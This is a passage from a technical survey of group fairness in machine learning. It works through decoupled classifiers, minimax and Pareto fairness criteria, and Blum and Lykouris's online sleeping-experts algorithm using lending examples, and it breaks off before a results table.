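Accuracy can also improve because people's circumstances have become worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, measure the lender's loss separately from the cost to applicants, for which they count either every refusal or only refusals of people who would have repaid. In their model, as in that of Liu and colleagues, loans change borrowers' scores. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, any guess about her is wrong half the time. If she gets a loan, defaults, and then has only a 30% chance of repaying the next one, a guess of default is wrong only 30% of the time. When predictions affect a group's members, a falling error rate is therefore weak evidence that the group is better off.

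### Separate classifiers and the groups' own preferences

Dwork and colleagues studied the simplest way to give each group its own rule, training a separate ("decoupled") classifier on each group's data. They showed why one classifier may not be enough even if it can use group membership as a feature. Suppose a single feature perfectly predicts the outcome in two groups, but a high value means yes in one group and no in the other. A linear rule adds up features using the same weights for everybody, so it can't do better than chance on both groups, whereas a separate linear rule for each group would make no mistakes.

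They call the loss from using one rule instead of several the cost of coupling. It is the largest difference, over all populations, between the loss of the best single rule and that of the best set of separate rules. It is at least 1/4 for linear rules and for decision trees of limited size. If the cost of coupling is φ, there is a population in which any one rule gives some group a loss at least φ higher than another rule in the class would, so in Blum and Lykouris's terms, each rule has a witness against it.

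Decoupling doesn't by itself guarantee good predictions for every group. The method of Dwork and colleagues trains several candidate classifiers for each group, which approve different numbers of people, and picks the combination that minimises a joint loss. The designer chooses this loss, which may include a penalty for inequality between groups. If a group has little data, the method can add examples from other groups at a reduced weight. In tests on 47 public datasets, with the first yes-or-no feature standing in for a sensitive attribute, the method often improved performance and much less often reduced it. Dwork and colleagues warn that using different classifiers for different groups is illegal for some tasks in some places, and that it is unclear how finely to divide people into groups.

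Decoupled classifiers, which are trained separately for each group, can lose their advantage when data is scarce. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that they did not beat a pooled model on Ham10000, a set of skin images, whether the groups were defined by gender or by age.

Ustun and colleagues deal with this risk by making decoupling conditional on two preference guarantees, which they define by error rates on new cases:

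- Rationality: each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model that ignores group membership.
- Envy-freeness: each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as the classifier of any other group.

These conditions are weaker than per-group optimality because they compare a group's classifier only with the pooled model and other groups' classifiers. A classifier can therefore meet them even if there is a better one for that group that the designer never trained.

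Ustun and colleagues illustrate the benefit of separate classifiers with two groups, of 604 and 600 people, for whom the same features predict opposite outcomes. These classifiers misclassify 33% of each group. A pooled classifier fits the slightly larger group and misclassifies 67% of the smaller one. Requiring the pooled classifier to be equally accurate for both groups gives each an error rate of 50%, which is worse than the 33% it would have with its own classifier.

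Their procedure starts with a pooled model and splits the population by one attribute at a time, training a new classifier for each part. It then tests the classifiers on data it did not train on and discards any set that violates a guarantee. A group needs enough data for its own classifier's advantage to be reliable, and their theorem requires four times as many examples when that advantage is half as large.

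They tried it on five datasets, covering income, sleep apnoea, lung cancer and two kinds of rearrest. It produced no detectable violations on any of them, whereas separate logistic regressions for all the smallest groups violated a guarantee on three. On the sleep apnoea data, two classifiers served six groups, and one group's accuracy rose by 30.8 percentage points. On the income data, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups widened by 1.9 points, which the guarantees allow. But the test assumes that a group prefers its classifier until the data show otherwise, and it could easily be too weak to find a violation in a small group. Himmelreich and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the designer instead.

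A group's preference is also only a majority preference. If its own classifier has a lower error rate than the pooled one, more members gain from switching than lose, but some may lose. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) argues more generally that group guarantees protect the average member and can allow blatant unfairness to individuals or large subgroups. It proposes relaxing demographic parity to allow unequal approval rates when they match individuals' own preferences.

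All these methods need to know who belongs to which group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) removes that requirement by dividing people into groups without demographic data and training a classifier for each, so that every group prefers its own classifier, judged by accuracy.

### Best-effort guarantees

Like Blum and Lykouris, Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare a predictor's accuracy on each group with that of the best rule for the group, but they try to cover groups that nobody has listed, starting with every possible subset of the data. Suppose an employer assigns candidates to one of two jobs. One trait perfectly predicts the right job for men and another does so for women, but the data don't record gender. If the employer uses only the first trait, all the mistakes fall on women. If it picks one of the two traits at random for each candidate, everyone for whom both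 traits point to the same job gets the right one, and everyone else has an even chance.

Their proportional fairness classifier generalises this idea. It is a lottery over the rules in H, with the odds chosen to maximise the sum of the logarithms of each person's chance of a correct prediction. The logarithm makes it very costly to leave anybody with almost no chance. For every subset g of the data, they prove that

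accuracy on g ≥ (g's share of the data) × (best accuracy on g)².

In the lending example, this guarantees only 0.8 × 0.9², or 65%, for A and 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, for B. The classifier did much better than these bounds in experiments, but for some sets of rules, no lottery can guarantee a substantially better result for every subset.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues aim to bring the error in each group that a weighted sum of features can pick out close to that group's own minimum. Their method, BeFair, is a game between a learner, which proposes rules, and an adversary, which looks for a group and a rule that does better on that group than the learner's current random mix of rules. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, BeFair cut the largest gap between any group's error and its minimum by about half on the COMPAS data and by a third on income data. But overall accuracy fell from 75% to 70%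 on COMPAS and from 83% to 79% on the income data.

The loss of accuracy comes partly from using one lottery for everybody. In the lending example, a lottery that picks rule 1 40% of the time misclassifies 16% of A and 26% of B. Each group's error rate is 6 percentage points higher than under its best rule, and the overall error is 18%. The per-group predictor has an overall error of 12% because it can apply a different rule to each group.

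BeFair also measures the shortfall in mistakes as a share of the whole dataset. When Krishnaswamy and colleagues allowed each group 1.1 times its lowest possible error, the largest remaining shortfall was about 1% of the data, or 10 extra mistakes among 1,000 applicants. Those mistakes would add 5 points to B's error rate, and a group of ten people would have no protection, because all ten could be misclassified.

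## The case for protecting the worst-off group

Minimax group fairness, unlike BeFair, uses the error rate within each group, so a group of ten counts for as much as a group of a thousand. A predictor meets this standard if its highest group risk is as low as any available predictor can make it. The designer looks for the predictor h that minimises

max over g of L(h | g).

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro proposed the standard for classification in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020). In *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), Diana, Gill and colleagues gave a training method and proved that it works. Researchers often call the idea Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged.

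Diana and colleagues, like Blum and Lykouris, object to making one group's predictions worse without helping another. Their example is a program that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families it covers may be disadvantaged, so equalising errors by making predictions worse for some of them wouldn't shift a benefit from richer families to poorer ones. Minimax fairness permits a higher error for one group only if this helps a group that is doing worse. Martinez and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the recorded labels are trustworthy. If past discrimination affected the labels, a predictor with a low error rate may only be reproducing that discrimination.

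In the lending example, no achievable predictor has an error below 20% on group B, so the lowest possible worst-group error is 20%. The equal-error predictor and the per-group predictor both reach 20%, but the best single rule has an error of 35% on B.

### Training by reweighting the groups

The method of Diana and colleagues is a game between a learner, which fits models, and a regulator, which decides how much each group counts. The available predictors include lotteries over the rules in H. A lottery's error on a group is the average of its rules' errors, weighted by the odds of using each. The game has four steps:

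1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error under that model), where η is a step size. Groups with higher errors gain weight relative to the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The final predictor is a lottery that gives each of the T models the same chance.

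With rules 1 and 2 from the lending example and η fixed at 1, the learner starts with rule 1 because A has 80% of the weight. B's weight then grows by about 28% a round relative to A's, and in the fifth round the learner switches to rule 2. Rule 2 has the same error on both groups, so their relative weights stop changing and the learner keeps using it. After 100 rounds, the lottery uses rule 1 in 4% of draws, and its error is 19.6% on A and 20.6% on B.

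The proof compares the lottery's worst-group error with the minimax value v, the lowest worst-group error that any available predictor can reach. The weights in each round can be scaled to add up to 1. The learner's model minimizes the weighted error, so its weighted error is no higher than the minimax predictor's, which is at most v because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The regulator's way of updating the weights guarantees that the weighted error, averaged over all rounds, is at most ε below the average error of the worst-served group. That group's average error, which is also its error under the final lottery, is therefore at most v + ε.

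With K groups, the game needs T = ln K / (2ε²) rounds to get within ε of the optimum. For a gap of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds with two groups and about 23,000 with a hundred. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best weighted model exactly. This is possible for linear regression but generally not for the 0-1 loss, where the method becomes a well-motivated heuristic.

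The groups may overlap, since the regulator needs only each group's error. The finished model also doesn't need group membership as an input, which matters in credit and insurance, where the law may forbid using protected attributes as features.

A strict minimax requirement can raise overall error substantially, so Diana and colleagues also describe a version that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. If the lender sets the limit at 25% instead of 20%, it can use rule 2 two-thirds of the time and rule 1 otherwise. B's error is then 25%, A's is 16.7%, and the overall error falls from 20% to 18.3%. Only this version is useful for false positive rates, because a lender can meet the strict requirement by refusing everybody, which gives every group a false positive rate of zero.

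### Why equal error rates can't help the worst-off group more

Suppose an equal-error predictor gives every group the error rate e. The minimax predictor minimizes the highest group error among available predictors, so its highest group error, v, is at most e. Every group's error under the minimax predictor is therefore at most e, and no group does better under the equal-error predictor.

If a group has lower error under the minimax predictor than under the equal-error predictor, choosing the equal-error predictor harms that group without helping any other. A designer who must equalize error can start from the minimax predictor and deliberately worsen predictions for the better-served groups until their error matches the worst-off group's. Martinez and colleagues prove that every group does at least as well this way as under any other equal-error predictor in the class.

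The proof applies only when both predictors come from the same set of candidates, so it doesn't compare a minimax model that ignores group membership with a post-processed model that uses it. It also covers only one loss at a time, so a predictor with the lowest worst-group error can still reject far more good borrowers in one group than in another. Finally, it assumes the available rules are fixed, so it doesn't address Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates gives lenders a reason to find better rules.

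Someone might also care about the gap between groups for its own sake. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, compare designers with different aims:

- A utilitarian designer minimises overall error.
- A Rawlsian designer minimises the larger of two group errors.
- An egalitarian designer minimises the difference between them.

They prove that if the algorithm can use group membership, every reasonable compromise between accuracy and equality gives the worse-off group its lowest achievable error. Only the better-off group's error varies. In the lending example, B's error is 20% whatever the designer's aim, and A's is between 10% and 20%. The utilitarian chooses 10% for A, the egalitarian chooses 20%, and the Rawlsian has no preference.

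If the algorithm can't use group membership, a designer may be able to narrow the gap in error by making predictions worse for both groups. Liang and colleagues show that concern for fairness can never justify this when each group's best predictor is more accurate for that group than for the other. Concern for fairness can sometimes justify it when one group is harder to predict even with its own best predictor, as may happen, for instance, if a hospital keeps less accurate records on poor patients.

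### What per-group optimality guarantees for the worst-off group

*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) describes minimax fairness as related to the problem of learning one predictor for many groups.

 The relation is exact in one direction. Suppose f meets the requirement of Rothblum and Yona, so that its excess risk is at most ε on every group. This holds for the group where f does worst, so

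max over g of L(f | g) ≤ (max over g of min over h of L(h | g)) + ε.

Now pick any single rule h′ in H. For each group, the best rule's risk is at most that of h′, which is at most the highest group risk of h′. This is true for every group, so the max-min on the right is no greater than the highest group risk of h′. It is also true for every choice of h′, including the one whose highest group risk is lowest. Therefore

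max over g of L(f | g) ≤ (min over h of max over g of L(h | g)) + ε.

If a predictor's risk on each group is within ε of the lowest achievable in H, its worst-group risk is at most ε above the minimax value over H. This also holds if H includes lotteries over rules, because a lottery can't have lower risk on a group than its best rule for that group.

The worst-group risk of f can also be well below the minimax value. Suppose rule 2 were wrong on 30% of A instead of 20%, and still wrong on 20% of B. The lowest worst-group error would then be 30% for a single rule and 24.3% for a lottery. A predictor that used rule 1 for A and rule 2 for B would have a worst-group error of 20%, which is possible because it isn't in H.

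The converse is false, because a minimax rule may not give every group its best achievable prediction. In the original example, rule 2 is minimax, with errors of 20% and 20%, but rule 1 has a lower error for one group. Minimax fairness allows any group's error to rise as high as v, no matter how much better another available rule would do for that group.

### Groups that are hard to predict

This becomes a serious problem if one group's outcomes are close to random. If the lending example included a group D whose members each had a 50% chance of repaying, every rule would be wrong for half of D, so v would be 50%. Any predictor with an error of at most 50% on A and B would then be minimax, and the lender could use a rule that is wrong for 45% of A.

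*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes this problem of outlier groups and suggests minimising the average error of the worst k groups. With k = 2, the lender would have to bring both A's and B's errors to 20% or less, but would have no reason to bring A's below 20%.

The difficulty is greater when nobody has listed the groups to protect. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2020) considers every possible group above a minimum size, including groups that depend on people's outcomes. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of one label and a 10% chance of the other. A group could combine the 10% of people who received their unlikely label with an equal number of others. Labels within this group are coin flips, whatever the features. If the minimum size is 20% of the population or less, the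 minimax predictor under squared loss therefore gives everybody a probability of 50%, which is useless.

### Pareto refinements

The usual reply is to also require that the predictor be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other available predictor lowers one group's risk without raising another's. Martinez and colleagues, in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, choose the Pareto-efficient predictor with the lowest worst-group risk, and describe this as avoiding "unnecessary harm". This requirement excludes a rule that is wrong about 45% of A, because rule 2 is better for A and B and no worse for D.

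Minimising the worst group's risk doesn't always meet this requirement. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) note in *Maximin Relative Improvement* that it guarantees only that no other predictor is better for every group at once. This weaker guarantee implies full Pareto efficiency when the loss is strictly convex, as squared loss is under suitable conditions.

Other fairness methods can also fail the requirement. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained models on American employment data with a penalty for unfairness. The resulting models could have been better for one sex without being worse for the other. The paper's alternative method considers only Pareto-efficient models and picks the one that scores best on the user's chosen fairness measure.

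Several predictors may still be both minimax and Pareto-efficient, as rules 1 and 2 are when group D is present. If the lender breaks the tie by overall error, it chooses rule 1, and B's error is 35%. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) instead minimise the highest group error, then the second highest among the remaining predictors, and so on. This leads to rule 2, under which A and B each have an error of 20%.

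Small estimation errors can greatly change the result of this procedure. In an example from Diana and colleagues, one model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups, and another has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The procedure selects the first model because its worst-group error is lower. But if the designer overestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error as 50.1% instead of 50%, a lottery that uses each model half the time also qualifies, with errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. The procedure then selects the lottery, and the third group's error rises from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate solution by comparing predictors at each step with those that remain after the earlier approximations, instead of with the exact solution.

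### When one group's gain is another's loss

Pareto efficiency doesn't help us decide whether to make a choice that benefits the hard-to-predict group a little but harms another group a lot. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a simple example. The outcome is always 0.1 in the first group, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The designer must make the same guess for everybody, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

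| Guess | Risk in first group | Risk in second group | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The minimax guess is 0.6, which lowers the second group's risk by 0.03 and raises the first group's by 0.21. Both guesses are Pareto-efficient. Most of the second group's risk is noise that no guess can remove, which contributes 0.25. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) describes the same problem in multisite studies of treatment effects, where a few noisy sites can drive the result.

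Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest excess risk instead, which they call minimax regret. This is equivalent to finding the smallest ε for which one of the candidates meets per-group optimality, and here it selects 0.3. But they also give a case where it does worse. Suppose three rules have risks in the two groups of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4). Minimax regret selects the second rule, because its largest excess risk is 0.5 and the third rule's is 0.51. Minimax selects the third rule, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Compared with the second rule, it raises the first group's risk by 0.01 and lowers the second group's by 0.5.

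Han and colleagues object that both criteria treat a unit of loss as equally important in every group. They measure relative improvement, the share of the possible gain that a group actually gets:

(baseline risk − actual risk) / (baseline risk − lowest achievable risk).

The new criterion maximises the smallest relative improvement over a baseline, which is a simple default such as predicting the average for everybody. In data on workers in North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible gain and left white workers worse off than under the baseline, while the new criterion gave both groups 57%. The possible gains of the two groups differed by more than a factor of two in 26% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature.

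For the lending example, take approving everyone as the baseline, which is wrong about 25% of A and 50% of B. The criteria then select different lotteries over rules 1 and 2:

| Criterion | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-group error | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Smallest largest excess risk | 16% | 26% | 18% |
| Largest smallest relative improvement | 14.3% | 28.6% | 17.1% |
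| Per-group predictor (not a lottery) | 10% | 20% | 12% |

The first three rows split the same loss differently between the groups, and each is Pareto-efficient among the lotteries. The per-group predictor is at least as good for both groups as any of them. If the lender adds it to the candidates, it becomes the only Pareto-efficient choice, so minimax fairness with the Pareto requirement selects the same predictor as per-group optimality.

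Legal limits or a shortage of data can prevent this, as they can with separate classifiers. The lender then has to decide which group bears the loss. The case for minimax fairness is strongest here, because group B has the higher error under every lottery except the one that always uses rule 2.

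## Predicting people one at a time: the algorithm of Blum and Lykouris

The lender in the examples so far knew how often each rule was wrong. A real lender has to learn this while making decisions, and the applicants it learns from may not resemble those who come later. A recession can make reliable borrowers default, and a new branch can bring in people whom the old data hardly covered. Blum and Lykouris therefore give a guarantee that holds for every sequence of people and outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses to make the lender do badly.

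### Regret on a group

Each applicant takes up one round, and there are T rounds. A round has four steps:

1. The lender sees the applicant's features, which show the groups the applicant belongs to.
2. Every available rule makes a prediction.
3. The lender picks one of the rules at random and follows it. The odds depend on how the rules did in earlier rounds.
4. The lender learns the outcome and works out the loss of every rule, including those it didn't follow.

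The lender's loss in a round is the average loss of the rules, weighted by the odds of following each. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single rule that turns out, in hindsight, to have been best. Regret on a group counts only the rounds in which a member of the group applies:

Reg(g) = (lender's total loss on members of g) − (minimum over h in H of h's total loss on members of g).

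The average regret on a group g, Reg(g)/T(g), plays the same role as excess risk, where T(g) is the number of members of g who apply. For example, if rule 2 is wrong about 2,000 of 10,000 members of group B and the lender's regret on B is 400, the lender is wrong about 24% of B, compared with 20% for rule 2. The aim is for the average regret to shrink towards zero on every group as more of its members apply.

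With no groups, standard methods keep average regret to the order of √(log|H| / T). If the groups are disjoint, the lender can run one of these methods separately for each group. But if the groups overlap, the separate runs may give different predictions for someone who belongs to two of them.

### Rules that sleep

Blum and Lykouris solve this with sleeping experts, a setting that Blum introduced in 1997. An expert is any source of predictions. In each round, some experts are awake and make predictions, while the rest are asleep and the learner can't follow them. The learner's regret against an expert counts only the rounds in which that expert was awake.

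The reduction makes a separate copy of each rule for each group. The copy "rule 2 for B" is awake when a member of B applies and asleep otherwise. There is also a copy of each rule that is always awake, which protects overall accuracy. With three rules and three groups, this makes 3 × 4 = 12 copies. Regret against "rule 2 for B" is then exactly the lender's regret against rule 2 on group B, so any algorithm with low regret against every copy has low regret on every group. If N is the number of copies, Blum and Lykouris's Theorem 3.1 guarantees

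- regret of order √(T(g) × log N) on every group g;
- regret of order √(T × log N) on the whole population.

The other groups affect the bound for g only through log N, however much they overlap with g. If a group proposes a new rule later, the algorithm treats the new copy as if it had been asleep until then. The proof needs a decomposable loss, so it doesn't cover averages of false positive and false negative rates. The reduction also helps with learning from a fixed set of past cases. Sun and colleagues still build on it.

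### How the algorithm chooses a rule

Blum and Lykouris use an algorithm called AdaNormalHedge, from Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*. It keeps two numbers for each copy. R is the lender's total loss minus the copy's total loss, over the rounds in which the copy was awake. C adds up the sizes of the same differences, ignoring their signs. Both start at 0, and together they determine the copy's weight:

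Φ(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)² / (3C)), with Φ(0, 0) = 1

w(R, C) = ½ × [Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1)].

The lender follows each awake copy with probability proportional to its weight. A copy that has done better than the lender has a positive R and a large weight. If R is −1 or less, the weight is 0. If every awake copy has weight 0, the lender picks one of them with equal probability.

In a simple example, A proposes only rule 1, the over-sixty-fives propose only rule 3, and there are no other copies.

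| Applicant | Chance of following rule 1 | Chance of following rule 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, in A | 50% | 50% | Repays, as only rule 3 predicted |
| Aged 30, in A | 100% | Asleep | Repays |
| Aged 68, in A | 8% | 92% | Defaults, as only rule 1 predicted |
| Aged 80, in A | 38% | 62% | |

The lender's loss on the first applicant is 0.5, rule 1's is 1 and rule 3's is 0, so R is −0.5 for rule 1 and 0.5 for rule 3. Their weights become 0.03 and 0.32. The second applicant changes nothing, because only one rule is awake and the lender has to follow it, so both have the same loss. After the third applicant, each rule has been wrong once about an older member of A, and R is 0.42 for both. But C is 1.42 for rule 1 and only 0.58 for rule 3. The same positive R gives a smaller weight when C is larger, so the lender still favours rule 3.

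AdaNormalHedge has no step size to set, while many older algorithms need one that suits the number of rounds. A lender rarely knows how many members of each group will apply, and a step size that suits a million people doesn't suit a group of 200.

The regret bound follows from a single fact about Φ. Luo and Schapire prove that, after T rounds, the average of Φ(R, C) over all N copies is at most M, where M is no more than 2.5 + 1.5 × ln(1 + T). This also covers sleeping copies, because we can treat a sleeping copy as having the same loss as the lender, which leaves its R and C unchanged. No single Φ can be larger than N times the average, so exp(R²/(3C)) ≤ N × M for every copy with a positive R. C is at most T(g) for a copy that belongs to group g, since the two losses can't differ by more than 1 in a round. Taking logarithms gives

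Reg(g) ≤ √(3 × T(g) × ln(N × M)).

With a million applicants and 12 copies, M is about 23. The regret on a group of 10,000 is at most 411 mistakes, or 4.1 percentage points. For the whole population it is at most 4,110 mistakes, or 0.4 points. With a thousand times as many copies, the limit for the group would rise only from 411 to 613, because N appears inside a logarithm.

The guarantee is weak for small groups. With 1,000 applicants, 200 of them in B, the limit on B's regret is 55 mistakes. Rule 2 makes 40 mistakes on B, so the lender could be wrong on B more than twice as often as rule 2 without breaking the guarantee. However, the limit is for the worst possible sequence, and regret is often much lower. Luo and Schapire show that, for experts that never sleep, if the rounds are independent and one expert is better than all others by a fixed margin on average, the expected regret against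 it hardly grows with T.

### When the lender sees only the loans it makes

The fourth step of each round is unrealistic for a lender, which learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan. A school likewise learns whether a student can cope with an honours class only if it admits the student. Researchers call this the apple tasting problem. If a few early defaults lead the lender to refuse everyone in a group, it will never see the evidence that could show it was wrong. It therefore has to explore by making some loans just to learn whether they are repaid.

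Blum and Lykouris analyse a stricter version of apple tasting called pay-for-feedback. Before each decision, the lender chooses whether to see the outcome. Seeing it adds a loss of 1, the same as the loss from a decision that is certain to be wrong. Any method for this version also works for apple tasting, because the lender can make the loan whenever the method calls for seeing the outcome. The choice to see the outcome doesn't depend on the prediction, so the outcomes the lender sees are a representative sample.

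They give three methods. All of them divide the applicants into phases, explore at random within each phase, and update the weights only when the phase ends. The explored person stands in for everyone in the phase, so the lender can estimate its regret on the phase by multiplying its regret on that person by the number of people in the phase. With k groups, the methods are:

- Separate learners. The lender runs an ordinary learner without sleeping experts in each cell of people who belong to exactly the same groups. A cell of n people has phases of n^(1/3) people.
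- Fixed phases. The lender runs one sleeping-experts learner for everybody and explores one person in every T^(1/3), whatever groups they belong to.
- Adaptive phases. The lender runs one sleeping-experts learner, and a phase ends as soon as some group g has had T(g)^(1/4) members in it. Each group has its own random exploration point, so a phase can explore several people. If the phase ends before a group reaches its point, the learner records a loss of zero for that group.

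The bound for fixed phases shows where the powers come from. The lender explores about T(g) / T^(1/3) members of g, and its regret on them is about the square root of that number. Multiplying by the phase length, T^(1/3), gives T^(1/6) × T(g)^(1/2).

The table compares the regret bounds for a group of 10,000 in a population of a million. The figures omit a constant factor and a factor of √(log N), which is about 1.6 for 12 copies.

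| Method | Bound | 3 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learners | 2^(k/3) × T(g)^(2/3) | 928 | 4,678 | 47,156 |
| Fixed phases | T^(1/6) × T(g)^(1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adaptive phases | k × T(g)^(3/4) | 3,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Lowest possible in this model | T(g)^(2/3) | 464 | 464 | 464 |

A bound of 10,000 or more guarantees nothing, because the group has only 10,000 members. Separate learners are slightly better than fixed phases with three groups and much worse with ten. Fixed phases look best over most of this range, but their bound depends on the size of the whole population. In a population of a million, a group of 100 gets a bound of 100, which guarantees nothing. Adaptive phases remove this dependence, but with three groups they give a group of 10,000 a better bound than fixed phases only if the population is larger than about 730 million.

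The last row comes from balancing two sources of regret. If the lender explores T^a people, its regret on them is about T^(a/2). Each of them stands for T^(1−a) people, so the total is T^(1−a/2). Learning the outcomes of the people it explores adds T^a. More exploration lowers the first term and raises the second, and both equal T^(2/3) when a is 2/3. Blum and Lykouris don't know whether any method can reach T(g)^(2/3) on every group without listing all the cells.

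This limit applies to pay-for-feedback but not to apple tasting, where exploring adds no loss if the lender was going to make the loan anyway. *Apple Tasting* (2023) proves that, without groups, regret can be held to order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. If the lender ran such a learner in each cell, its regret on a group made up of four cells would be of order √(4 × T(g)), or 200 for a group of 10,000, but this regret also grows exponentially with the number of groups. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it considers people.

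A recommender system gets even less feedback than a lender, because it learns only how much a user likes the items it showed. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, compare ways of serving overlapping groups with this limited feedback. Using a separate learner for each cell guarantees low regret on every group, but the guarantee weakens as the number of cells grows. They also try two methods that keep one set of item averages per group and share it across cells. These methods have no such guarantee, and in one constructed case the regret on a group grows in proportion to T. This can happen because a group's average for an item comes only from the members who saw it, and they may not be typical of the group.

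In simulations, the better approach depended on the users' tastes. Ling and Ziani built one simulation from the memberships of eight Goodreads book clubs, assuming that someone in several clubs has the average of those clubs' tastes. Sharing data across cells usually helped in that simulation. In another, based on board game ratings, people in a cell could have quite different tastes from the larger groups they belonged to, and separate learners usually did as well or better.

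Small groups face a more general difficulty when feedback is limited. Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, study a learner that sees only the loss of the option it picks. They prove that any algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret over all T rounds can have regret against some option that is proportional to the number of rounds in which that option was awake. If the option is rarely awake, this regret can still be small compared with T, so an algorithm can be optimal for the population while its average regret on a small group never shrinks.

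### Why a group might hide a rule

Low regret on every group makes the shared system individually rational, because in the long run no group would gain much by leaving. Blum and Lykouris also ask whether a group would willingly tell the lender every rule it knows. In game theory, a system is incentive compatible if nobody gains by hiding or misreporting information, which here means that, in the long run, no group should get better predictions by withholding a rule.

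Their Theorem 4.1 shows that AdaNormalHedge fails this test. Group E contains everyone and group S contains every second applicant. There are three rules:

- The lender's own rule has a loss of 1 on every member of S and 0 on everybody else.
- E's rule has a loss of 0.2 on everyone.
- S's rule has a loss of 0.2 on members of S and is asleep for everyone else.

The best combination is to use S's rule for S and the lender's rule for everyone else. With 1,000 applicants, this gives a total loss of 500 × 0.2, or 100. If E hides its rule, the algorithm does roughly this, because it soon learns to use S's rule for members of S and has only the lender's rule for everyone else.

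If E reveals its rule, the algorithm must choose between that rule and the lender's for people outside S. The lender's rule now has a very poor record. R falls by about 0.8 for each member of S and rises by at most 0.2 for each other person, so after a few rounds the weight of the lender's rule is 0. The algorithm therefore uses E's rule for people outside S at least half the time, which adds at least 500 × ½ × 0.2, or 50, to the total loss.

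| | E hides its rule | E reveals its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on members of S | 100 | 100 |
| Loss on everybody else | 0 | at least 50 |
| Total loss for E | 100 | at least 150 |

These figures leave out the early rounds, when the algorithm is still learning. The regret guarantee holds in both cases. The best single rule for E has a loss of 200 if E reveals its rule and 500 if it doesn't, and the algorithm does better than either. But regret is measured against the best single rule for the whole group, and here a combination of rules is twice as good.

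The example also complicates the idea that a group can deal with unfair predictions by proposing a better rule. E's rule is better than the lender's, with an average loss of 0.2 compared with 0.5, but once S has proposed its own rule, adding E's makes the predictions worse. This happens whoever supplies E's rule, so a lender that already knows every rule has the same problem. According to Blum and Lykouris, the same thing can happen with other sleeping-experts algorithms that keep one weight for each expert, because a single weight can't reflect that a rule is bad for some members of a group and excellent for others.

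They fix this by giving each cell its own learner. In the example, the learner for S settles on a rule with a loss of 0.2, and the learner for everybody else settles on the lender's rule, whether or not E reveals its own. Each learner uses multiplicative weights. After every round, it multiplies each rule's weight by (1 − η) to the power of that rule's loss, where η is a small step size. The algorithm restarts with a smaller η each time the number of people in the cell exceeds the current estimate.

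The proof needs an unusual property of multiplicative weights. With a fixed η, it does neither much worse nor much better than the best rule. Hiding a rule can't improve the best remaining rule in a cell, so it can't help the group much. The drawback is that k groups may need 2^k learners, each with its own share of the data.

Blum and Lykouris asked whether an efficient algorithm could give both guarantees, so that no group gains by leaving or by hiding a rule. The question still appears to be open in late 2026. Later work on the online problem has mostly addressed a different obstacle, the number of rules and groups that an algorithm has to list.

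### Too many rules and groups to list

The original method keeps a weight for every pairing of a rule with a group, which works for a few rules but not for linear rules, since there are infinitely many of them. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) keeps only one expert per group. Each expert is a learner that picks rules for its group using any standard online method, and AdaNormalHedge chooses among the learners whose groups include the current person.

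Every learner updates whenever a member of its group arrives, even if the algorithm followed a different one. Its total loss on group g is therefore at most some amount α(g) above that of the best rule. AdaNormalHedge in turn does at most about √(T(g) × log k) worse than the learner for g, where k is the number of groups. Adding the two gives

Reg(g) ≤ α(g) + O(√(T(g) × log k)).

For linear regression with d features, α(g) grows only like d × ln(1 + T(g)), plus a term for the size of the best rule's weights. The running time is polynomial in the number of groups and features, and the method does not require a list of rules. Acharya and colleagues also extend the fixed-phase method for one-sided feedback to some large classes of rules, with the same T^(1/6) × T(g)^(1/2) dependence on population and group size.

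They tested the method on the medical costs of 1,338 people, with overlapping groups by age, sex, weight and smoking. The comparison was a single online regression for everyone, which could shift its predictions up or down for each group but couldn't give the other features different weights in different groups. The experiments in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* gave these results, where losses are total squared errors on costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

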